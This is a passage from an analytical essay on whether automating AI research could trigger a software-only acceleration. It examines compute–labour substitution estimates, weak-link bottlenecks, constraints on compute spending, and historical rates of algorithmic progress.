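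If compute and labour are complements in software research, the slower-growing one limits progress in the long run. The term 1−γ then drops out, and h must exceed one half when r_A is 1. The six-year simulation fails this test at 5% automation in the other fields but would pass it at 8%, or at 11% if returns to chip research are 3. But on fixed hardware, no amount of automation could sustain an acceleration when the inputs are complements and φ is below 1. The sceptics' strongest result therefore depends heavily on how long the stock of compute stays fixed.

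More chips help much less if research needs near-frontier experiments, because the compute each experiment needs grows with the largest training runs. To run more of these experiments, a laboratory would have to limit the size of its largest run while its research compute grew, and a company racing others may not want to do that.

### Weak links

All these thresholds assume that the work still done by people never becomes a hard limit. That assumption holds for a Cobb-Douglas function but not when tasks are complements, because the tasks left to people then limit progress whether they make up 87% of the work or 10%.

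In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the whole economy on this idea. In their model, people or machines can do each task, but the tasks are complements. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and one task accounts for 2% of costs, making that task free and unlimited would raise output by about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence comes from American industries. They find that in private business since 1950, people's productivity at individual tasks has hardly changed, while the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster. Growth came mostly from moving more tasks to machines. If the set of automated tasks had not changed since 1950, 87% of the growth in overall productivity up to 2023 would have been lost, however much the machines improved. The weakest part of this work is the measurement of which tasks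 firms automated each year. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call it "heroic" themselves.

In the paper's model, automation then speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. Growth accelerates for at least 50 years, but if AI continues the historical pattern for private business, it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Even then, this happens only after the last weak links are gone. The March 2026 version of the paper says its numbers may change.

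Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks delay growth but think they are unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether. They compare economies that all end up 100 times richer once every task is automated. The more strongly tasks complement each other, the later the growth comes, because some bottlenecks remain until the last tasks are automated. With strong complementarity, output rises little for a long time and then rises sharply. They take the possibility of slow automation more seriously, since it could spread the same gains over many decades.

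### How fast automation has to advance

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly conclude that, in research, bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough. The ceiling formula from Tadepalli's model of AI research, (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), indicates roughly how fast. Raising the ceiling by 1% requires cutting the human-only share, 1−α, by about (1−σ)%. With σ at 0.5, halving that share raises the ceiling fourfold.

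This lets us translate growth forecasts into speeds of automation. The table uses σ = 0.5 and assumes a constant workforce whose productivity at each task doesn't change, roughly as Jones and Tonetti found for the past. The growth rates come from forecasts, but the halving times are a new calculation.

| Growth of output per year | Human-only share has to halve at least every |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 56 years |
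| 13% | 11 years |
| 30% | 5 years |

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, shows how much growth forecasts depend on the speed of automation. In Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because automation would happen earlier than Jones assumes. To sustain 30%, the tasks that only people can do would have to halve about every five years throughout the economy, including in care work, construction and the courts.

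That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but those standards come from machines that each did a few kinds of task. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that economists and AI researchers disagree mostly because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint on growth.

AI research is much narrower than the whole economy, and its tasks may be automated faster. Tadepalli estimates the speed from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli also finds that, among the longer of METR's 96 tasks, the share of working time in tasks above a given length falls by about 60% each time that length doubles. If the pattern holds for AI research, each doubling of the time horizon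 automates about 60% of the work that remained for people.

Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more compute. His model holds compute fixed, so he counts only the growth from software. At that rate, the human-only share would fall by about 69% a year, halving every seven months. In his model, it has to halve only about every two years to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. His estimate of "capability returns", which compares these rates, is 3.45. Anything above 1 is fast enough, but his 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2.

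If compute keeps growing as it has, the other 54% counts too, and the human-only share falls by about 92% a year. These estimates ask a lot of 96 well-defined tasks. Choosing a research programme for a laboratory is not a longer version of fixing a bug, and success half the time is a generous definition of automation. (The definition matters less for the speed than for the level, because METR found the same doubling time when it required 80% success.)

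Tadepalli's second condition, that AI systems become more efficient quickly enough, is the tighter of the two constraints in 80% of his simulations. Efficiency has to improve because spreading a fixed stock of inference compute over more tasks doesn't add AI labour. He estimates "efficiency returns" of 1.07, barely above the required 1, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.5. More chips would relieve this constraint directly, because they can run more AI researchers even if efficiency doesn't improve.

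Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so it can be used only to predict whether people will hold back automated research. It implies that they probably won't for long if the trend in time horizons continues.

### Paying for more compute

So far spending on chips has risen with output. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Across the economy, more capable AI raises output, and people invest part of the gain in chips. Within a company, better models bring in more revenue, which the company uses to buy chips. They consider it obvious that the second effect is already under way.

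Their condition for an acceleration adds up three kinds of loop. The first is the familiar loop through algorithms. In the second, revenue buys compute to run experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms. In the third, which involves no research, a company trains a larger model, earns more from it and uses the money to train a still larger one. The third loop could sustain an acceleration by itself if 1% more training compute raised the company's budget by more than 1%.

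A crude calculation suggests that 1% more compute brings in less than 1% more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with some companies well above that, and that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even if larger training runs caused all the revenue growth, 1% more compute would have brought in only about 0.7% to 0.8% more revenue, and better algorithms and new customers must have caused some of that growth. Falling chip prices work in the other direction, since the same revenue buys more compute each year. Reinvested revenue only has to make up the shortfall left by improvements in hardware and algorithms.

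Laboratories finance most of their spending, including chips, with outside investment rather than revenue, so the loop depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn. This can speed up the loop, because a company can buy chips years before its models earn enough to pay for them. The loop can also reverse if expectations fall, even while the models keep improving.

The economy-wide loop has hardly started. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Executives may be poor at forecasting such a fast-changing technology, but gains of that size would finance very little extra compute.

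Physical delays weaken these loops further. A single laboratory can get more chips within months by outbidding someone else, but laboratories as a whole can get more only from increased production, which may require factories that don't exist yet. Suppose every dollar spent on compute leads, after some delay, to three dollars of further spending. If the delay is six months, spending rises ninefold a year. If new chip factories and power plants stretch the delay to three years, spending rises by only 44% a year, even though the return on each dollar is the same.

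Power could become scarce first. If the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and each unit of computation takes 30% less electricity every year, demand for power rises about 2.3-fold a year. A company whose data centres draw one gigawatt today, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need 65 gigawatts in five years. The 30% is illustrative, but even at 50%, the company would need 12 gigawatts.

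The supply of capital is another limit. If the price of computation also falls by 30% a year, spending on AI chips rises about 2.3-fold a year. An industry that starts with 1% of the economy's output would need 28% after four years and 65% after five, unless output had begun to grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on compute. Compute could keep growing under any of these constraints. Once the industry's share of output can't rise, compute grows only as fast as output rises and chips get cheaper, which with 3% economic growth would be about 1.5-fold a year.

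That slowdown would matter a lot if automated research fell just short of a software-only acceleration. In the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, with r = 1.2 and γ = 0.5, algorithmic efficiency (A) eventually grows three times as fast as compute, measured in doublings. A would then rise about 36-fold a year if compute grew 3.3-fold a year, but only a little more than threefold if compute grew 1.5-fold. The slower rate is close to what laboratories already achieve with human researchers.

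The timing of automation therefore matters. If AI systems take over most research while investors will still finance a tripling of compute each year, the added compute can offset much of the shortage of experiments. If they take over after power or capital has become the limit on compute growth, laboratories will be much closer to the fixed-compute case. AI systems could still speed up chip research and power plant construction, but a single project in those industries takes years.

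## Estimates from prices and spending

One way to estimate σ is to look at what AI companies buy. Compute keeps getting cheaper relative to salaries. If it can easily replace researchers' thinking, companies should buy much more compute per researcher, but if research needs the two in fixed proportions, that ratio should hardly change.

The argument assumes that companies minimise their costs. A company that wants a certain amount of research as cheaply as possible adjusts its mix until the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. With the CES function, this implies

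ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of human researchers, w is their average pay and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope is σ. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher quadruples when σ is 2, doubles when σ is 1 and rises by 41% when σ is 0.5. As compute gets cheaper, its share of research spending grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1.

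### Four companies, 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu estimated this equation for OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They assumed that AI systems did none of the research labour before 2025. (The periods they list add up to 25 company-years, but their regressions use 27 observations.)

Much of the data involves guesswork. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu estimated pay by dividing the staff costs in DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early non-profit filings by headcount, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, news reports and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price per arithmetic operation of the chips each company probably used. A company's training compute for a given year is the total for the models in Epoch AI's database that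 it released that year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year.

Each company has its own constant in the regression, so the estimate of σ comes from changes within companies. With raw compute as the input, σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If σ is zero, more labour would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

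The table shows these estimates and the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran. The first number in brackets is the ordinary standard error. The second, where available, also allows for errors in the data.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
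| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Going two of the larger standard errors either side of the main estimates gives ranges of 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. These ranges may still be too narrow, because standard errors of this type are unreliable with only four companies.

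The raw-compute result is also less stable than it appears. The data from 2020 onwards can't rule out a σ below 1. When compute prices are calculated differently, the estimate is 0.89, which is close to Cobb-Douglas but slightly on the side of complements. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but that description is too generous for the check on compute prices.

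Neither main estimate is believable as a general description of research. With γ = 0.5, a σ of 2.58 implies that a laboratory would keep about a third of its research effort if it lost all its research compute. A σ of zero implies that more of one input would normally add nothing, yet laboratories pay heavily for more of both.

### Why one added variable reverses the result

The second regression adds training compute as an explanatory variable and is otherwise the same as the first. Training compute is included because the relevant price is now that of a near-frontier experiment, which is the price of an operation multiplied by the size of the experiment. Training runs grew much faster than operations got cheaper, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper.

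An illustrative example shows why this matters so much. Suppose a company's research compute and training compute both grow 4.5-fold a year, its staff grows 1.9-fold, and pay rises by 40% a year relative to the price of compute. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. We can then calculate σ from the same purchases in three ways, depending on what research needs:

| What research needs | Yearly change in its price relative to pay | Yearly change in its quantity per employee | Implied σ |
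|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | Falls to 71% | Rises 2.4-fold | 2.6 |
| Experiments of a fixed capability | Falls to 24% | Rises 7.1-fold | 1.4 |
| Near-frontier experiments | Rises 3.2-fold | Falls to 53% | 0.55 |

The company spends the same money in each row, and its research compute bill grows by about 70% a year relative to its wage bill. An input that takes a growing share of the budget is a substitute for labour if it is getting cheaper and a complement if it is getting more expensive. So when steady trends dominate the data, the estimate of σ is above 1 for operations if and only if it is below 1 for near-frontier experiments, whatever the ratio of research to training compute.

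The opposite results are therefore two interpretations of the same fact, that spending on research compute grew faster than spending on staff. Choosing between them requires knowing whether research needs operations or near-frontier experiments, which we can't determine from the spending data.

The middle row comes from a point the two economists conceded when readers commented on a draft. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the price of useful compute has fallen faster than the price of chips, and the first regression leaves this out. The correction moves σ towards 1 but not below it. The correction also matters less for predicting an acceleration, because σ drops out of the test if experiments get cheaper in step with A.

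Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, −0.10, is well below the 0.55 in the last row because their regression includes training compute as a separate variable. They set research compute at a third of training compute, so two company-years with equal training compute also have equal research compute. Any difference in compute per employee between them comes from headcount. An estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, 10% higher relative pay was associated with about 1% more staff. This is weak evidence that the inputs are perfect complements, though σ could still be well below 1.

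This also undermines an argument for preferring the second regression. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But training compute is, apart from a constant factor, part of the quantity the regression is meant to explain, so adding it would probably change the estimate even if the raw-compute version were correct.

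### How companies divide their compute

According to Epoch AI, the press reports that appear to be the source of the one-third ratio gave OpenAI's 2024 spending as $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, bringing total research and development compute to $5 billion.

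Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models had cost only about $500 million in total. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research", but most of the $3 billion must have gone to something other than the final runs.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Using documents the companies published before their stock-market listings, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 22.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. If all other R&D compute spending counts as research, the ratio of research to training compute is 3.4 at MiniMax, 7.1 at Z.ai and 9.4 at OpenAI,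 far above one third.

These ratios compare spending, but the regression should use counts of computing operations. Denain and Wu note that chips do less work per hour in experiments than in final runs, because experiments involve more waiting, failed jobs and debugging. If chips did half as much work per hour in experiments as in final runs, OpenAI's ratio would be about 4.7. The remainder also includes work such as generating synthetic data, which isn't quite the same as testing ideas.

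An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time. If the true ratio was always 9 instead of one third, research compute was 27 times as large in every year, which changes only the constant in the regression. Differences in the ratio between companies don't matter either, because each company has its own constant.

If the ratio in the illustrative example rose 27-fold over ten years, research compute grew faster than assumed, and σ for raw compute is 3.5 instead of 2.6. If the ratio fell 27-fold, σ is 1.6. The raw-compute estimate is therefore too low if experiments took a growing share of compute and too high if they took a shrinking share.

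For near-frontier experiments, the error biases the estimate of σ if the ratio changed with relative prices, but not if it changed only with the size of training runs, because the added variable then absorbs the error. If the ratio rose by about 5% for every 10% rise in relative pay, with training compute unchanged, the true σ would be about 0.4 instead of −0.10. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong because they effectively assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. The figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai can't correct it because they cover about a year each.

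More recent accounts don't provide the missing series. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at least an estimated $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. That was about five times as much as a year earlier. But the IPO filing treats compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how the company divides it between training and research. Internal use also includes running Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for the company's staff, which partly counts as labour in the research equation.

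If companies minimise costs, a single year's spending shares show how much compute contributes at the margin, but not how well labour could replace it. Press reports put OpenAI's salaries in 2024 at $700 million. Compute's share of combined spending on salaries and research compute was 59% if research compute was $1 billion, and 87% if it was the $4.5 billion that Epoch AI's estimate leaves outside final training runs.

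Counting share awards raises staff costs and so lowers compute's share. Whitfill and Wu assume that salaries are 40% of total pay, which would bring OpenAI's staff costs to $1.75 billion. Compute's share would then be 36% on the narrow definition of research compute and 72% on the wide one. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

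This range for compute's share, from 36% to 87%, allows very different outcomes. At ρ = −0.4, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 12-fold if compute's share is 36%, but only 1.4-fold if it is 87%. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a software-only acceleration requires returns to research (r) above 1.6 with the lower share and above 7.4 with the higher one. Even a perfect estimate of σ would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement until we know what laboratories spend on experiments.

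### Other errors and the readers' objections

Chip prices fell as AI development grew, which probably biases the raw-compute estimate upwards. Companies bought more compute partly because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them, but the regression attributes that growth to cheaper compute. Whitfill and Wu also mention that tools that make researchers more productive could bias the estimate upwards by raising both researchers' pay and compute use.

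They tried to deal with this by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that should affect what a company pays but not how it does research. The results hardly changed. But local wages also follow trends, so the instrument may not separate the effect of prices from other changes during the decade. In the near-frontier regression, the instrument also falls just short of the usual standard for predicting relative pay.

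The headcounts probably bias the raw-compute estimate in the other direction. If companies hired more salespeople and support staff as they began selling products, the number of researchers grew more slowly than total staff. Compute per researcher therefore grew faster than compute per employee, and the true σ is higher than the estimate. The effect on the near-frontier estimate is uncertain because it depends on whether the mix of staff changed with relative pay or with the size of training runs.

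A reader of the draft pointed out that Epoch AI's list of notable models captures only a small part of what companies train. Whitfill and Wu's method puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost around $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that understating compute by the same factor every year doesn't affect the slope, but they agreed that the discrepancy should lower confidence in the result. If companies became more secretive over time, the understatement would have grown, so compute would have grown faster than measured and the raw-compute estimate of σ would be too low.

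Another reader questioned whether AI companies minimise costs in the simple way the model assumes. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it 1.18 times as fast. Researchers would then contribute about 2.5 times as much as compute at the margin, though by his figures the company spent 0.28 times as much on them as on compute. Under the model's assumption the two ratios should be equal, but they differ by a factor of 9.

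In reply, the economists cited OpenAI's reported salaries and research compute, which give a spending ratio of 0.7 and a gap of about 3.5. The wider definition of research compute would make the gap much larger. They accepted that the cost model might be wrong, since hiring very quickly is expensive and bulk buyers of chips get discounts. These effects can bias the estimate of σ if they change over time.

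Compute shortages cause a similar problem. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. An hour of chip time is then worth more to the company than the rental price, because running an experiment means turning away paying customers. If this gap widened as demand for AI grew, the cost of compute to the company fell more slowly than the price data suggest, and the raw-compute estimate is again too low.

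One commenter also raised Davidson's point that AI systems would become smarter and faster, not just more numerous. The economists agreed that their model treats all labour as alike. Even an accurate estimate of σ from past hiring would therefore be evidence mainly about adding more researchers of the existing kind.

### Estimates borrowed from manufacturing

No better estimate for AI research seems to have appeared since. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, list only the 2025 study and call its findings inconclusive. Many forecasts therefore still use values from other industries.

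The most frequently borrowed value is the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used. It comes from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014), a study of how American manufacturers substitute capital for labour. They compared factories in areas with high and low wages, and found an elasticity of around one half for a typical factory. The value for manufacturing as a whole was higher because, when wages rise, factories that rely more on machines can undercut their rivals and gain customers, which shifts the sector further towards capital than individual factories shift.

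Similarly, a project at an AI laboratory may have little room to replace experiments with thinking, but the laboratory can move staff and AI researchers to projects that need fewer experiments. This could make its overall σ higher than the σ of its typical project. How much higher depends on how many useful projects need little compute, which manufacturing data don't measure.

The economic estimates that Davidson cites correspond to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which overlaps with the upper end of the uncertainty range for Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate. This overlap is only weak confirmation, because the factory studies measure the response to changes in the price of machines or labour, while the near-frontier estimate depends on the assumption that research needs ever larger experiments.

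The difference between short-run and long-run elasticities applies to AI research better than any single estimate does. In Jones's theory the elasticity eventually rises to 1, but Oberfield and Raval's results suggest that it may stay below 1. Their estimate is below 1 even though differences in local wages last for decades, which gives factories plenty of time to adapt.

AI companies have had much less time to adjust. Anthropic links its revenue to computing capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and several of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Compute per employee in any one year therefore partly reflects decisions made at earlier prices, and yearly data may understate how far a laboratory could eventually change its mix of compute and staff.

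Oberfield and Raval could compare many factories that faced different wages in the same year. The four AI companies faced much the same fall in chip prices at the same time, so their records provide very little independent variation for estimating σ. The factory estimate is better measured, but it comes from manufacturing. For AI research, 0.7 is a reasonable value to try in a model, and so are 0.5 and 1.

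## What the record of algorithmic progress shows

Spending data leave the elasticity of substitution very uncertain, but the history of AI provides another kind of evidence. If algorithms improved quickly while research inputs grew slowly, the returns to research must be high. Most forecasts of a software-only acceleration base their value of r on a comparison between the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, both of which are hard to measure.

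### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers usually measure a new method's benefit as a gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given result. The best-known estimate of the overall rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models and found that algorithmic efficiency (A) grew about threefold a year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study.

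Later estimates are mostly higher. Cunningham and colleagues list two for the whole process of building a model. Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times a year, and Ho estimates 10 times a year in his 2026 review for Epoch AI. Ho calls his figure a best guess, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

Part of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. After pretraining, companies train their models further to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. But companies publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining, so even the broader estimates mostly reflect pretraining.

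Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the method used. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the training compute they needed fell. There are usually only a few such models, and the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that drop over a year gives an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

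The alternative is a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. It makes better use of sparse data but needs stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any date, which he now calls clearly false. Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

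Ho still thinks "several times a year" is about right, because different methods and individual comparisons give similar estimates. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. If companies tune their models to such tests, this estimate is somewhat too high.

None of these numbers measures inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Tadepalli uses an estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. Because this estimate covers few models and a short period, he combines it with three estimates of training efficiency and settles on an improvement of 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5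 to 7.5. This rate affects the results of his simulations more than anything else. A software-only acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### From growth rates to returns

If A doubles every eight months and research effort every twelve, the ratio of their growth rates gives an r of 1.5. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied this idea to several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently since 2013. The strength of each version shows how much less compute it needs to play as well as an older one. They estimated r for chess at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

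Other fields have poorer data and much wider 90% intervals for r: 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision, 0.5 to 3.7 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 1.3 to 6.9 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) reduces these results to a single value of about 1.25. That value is reasonable for a model, but it doesn't show that r is probably below 1 in the field with the best measurements.

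Choosing how to measure research input is especially difficult. Suppose a field's leading projects grow from 10 people to 100 while the wider field grows from 1,000 to 2,000. The leading projects have doubled their staff 3.3 times and the wider field only once, so r is 3.3 times as high when measured using the whole field. The data often can't settle which count to use, because Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect.

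In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by the number of published papers and assumed that efficiency grew at a constant rate. Their central estimates are above the threshold of 1 in all three fields, including 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models. The entire 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is also above 1.

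Paper counts are a crude measure of research, though. Ho and Whitfill note that a count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which came largely from computer vision. A count restricted to AI companies similarly leaves out the academic research those companies use. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than at the companies, so including academia would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

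Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures research input by the number of researchers. It assumes that the efficiency of language models doubles every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and 3.6 months for the cost of running models. The 3.6-month estimate also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Tadepalli summarises the paper's values of r as a range from 1 to 4. But measuring research input by researchers alone is risky, because their compute grew even faster than their numbers.

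### Crediting labour with the work of compute

Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that includes compute, using figures for OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while Ho and Whitfill put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year. As continuous growth rates (natural logarithms), these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1.

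If all the progress came from staff, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. This would be comfortably enough for an acceleration if research needed only thinking. But Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 67% of research spending, so in the Cobb-Douglas case research effort grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. When only labour grows, just a third of that counts, so 1% more labour eventually raises A by 0.32%. Crediting all the progress to labour has made labour look about four times as productive as it was.

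The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress, including Ho's best guess of tenfold and both ends of his range.

| Yearly growth of A | r if labour gets all the credit | r with both inputs | Labour's part, (1−γ)r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 50-fold | 4.60 | 3.40 | 1.12 |

In the Cobb-Douglas case with a fixed amount of compute for experiments, a software-only acceleration requires the last column to be above 1, which would take about 33-fold progress a year. If the compute needed per experiment falls in step with increases in A, the requirement applies to the third column instead, and tenfold progress a year easily meets it.

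(Ho's review says that moving from threefold to tenfold progress should raise estimates of r "several-fold". It should only about double them, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. The increase would be smaller still if research inputs also grew faster in the years of tenfold progress.)

The result also depends on compute's share of research spending. If that share is only 36%, the lowest figure for OpenAI in the previous section, tenfold progress gives 1.5 in the last column instead of 0.66. As a correction, Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of r by two-thirds, which puts all of them below 1. If the number of papers mainly reflects the number of researchers, even this correction is too small, because some of the progress attributed to labour in the original estimates would have come from compute.

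Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns has the same problem, because he divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff alone. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for compute, his estimate falls to about 0.8. His model deliberately leaves out experimental compute, so the higher estimate has a narrower meaning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem in their rough calculation by assuming that efficiency, staff and research compute all triple every year. This gives an r of 1 whatever the spending shares, but it doesn't show how much progress labour could make alone.

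The historical growth rates can't supply the shares either. Let a be the percentage by which A eventually rises after a lasting 1% rise in research compute, and b the same for labour. Ho and Whitfill's figures then require only that

1.3a + 0.85b = 1.1

If compute had no effect, b would be 1.29, and if labour had no effect, a would be 0.85. The estimate based on spending shares, a = 0.64 and b = 0.32, fits the data exactly as well as either extreme, as does every combination in between. More years of data wouldn't help separate the two effects if compute and staff kept growing at the same rates as before. We would need periods in which one grew much faster than usual relative to the other.

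The record can therefore show roughly how fast algorithms improve when staff and compute grow together as they have in recent years, but not how fast algorithms would improve if AI systems multiplied the labour while the number of chips stayed the same.

### Gains that depend on the size of the model

These calculations treat A as a single number, as if a new method saved the same proportion of compute in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without important innovations of the past decade. Most changes, such as better ways of encoding word order, gave gains of less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so the total gain over the oldest design was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

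The switch from LSTMs to transformers was the exception. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can look back at each earlier word directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

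Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger training runs of 2017 and estimated the transformer's advantage there at about 77-fold. At 2023 compute levels, even an early type of transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage. The trend implies that each tenfold increase in training compute slightly more than doubles the advantage. A laboratory that tested the transformer only on tiny models would have found a useful improvement, but a much smaller one than the transformer later provided at larger scales.

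The second innovation that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. An influential rule from 2020 allocated too much compute to model size. This made little difference in small runs but wasted a growing share of compute in larger ones. A new rule in 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling, corrected the mistake and gave an estimated 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale.

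Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.1 per year. These two innovations produced 88% of the doublings in that gain. For training runs of about 10^16 operations, which are tiny by current standards, the total gain over roughly a decade may have been only 20-fold, or a factor of about 1.3 per year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work with somewhat higher figures, a factor of 1.5 per year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. On both sets of figures, A doubled in roughly a year or less in the largest runs and in about two years or more in small ones.

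Growth in training compute can look like algorithmic progress. Suppose a company stops improving its algorithms and only trains ever larger transformers, with compute growing at the historical rate of about fourfold a year. Its algorithmic efficiency would rise 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against the transformers it started with.

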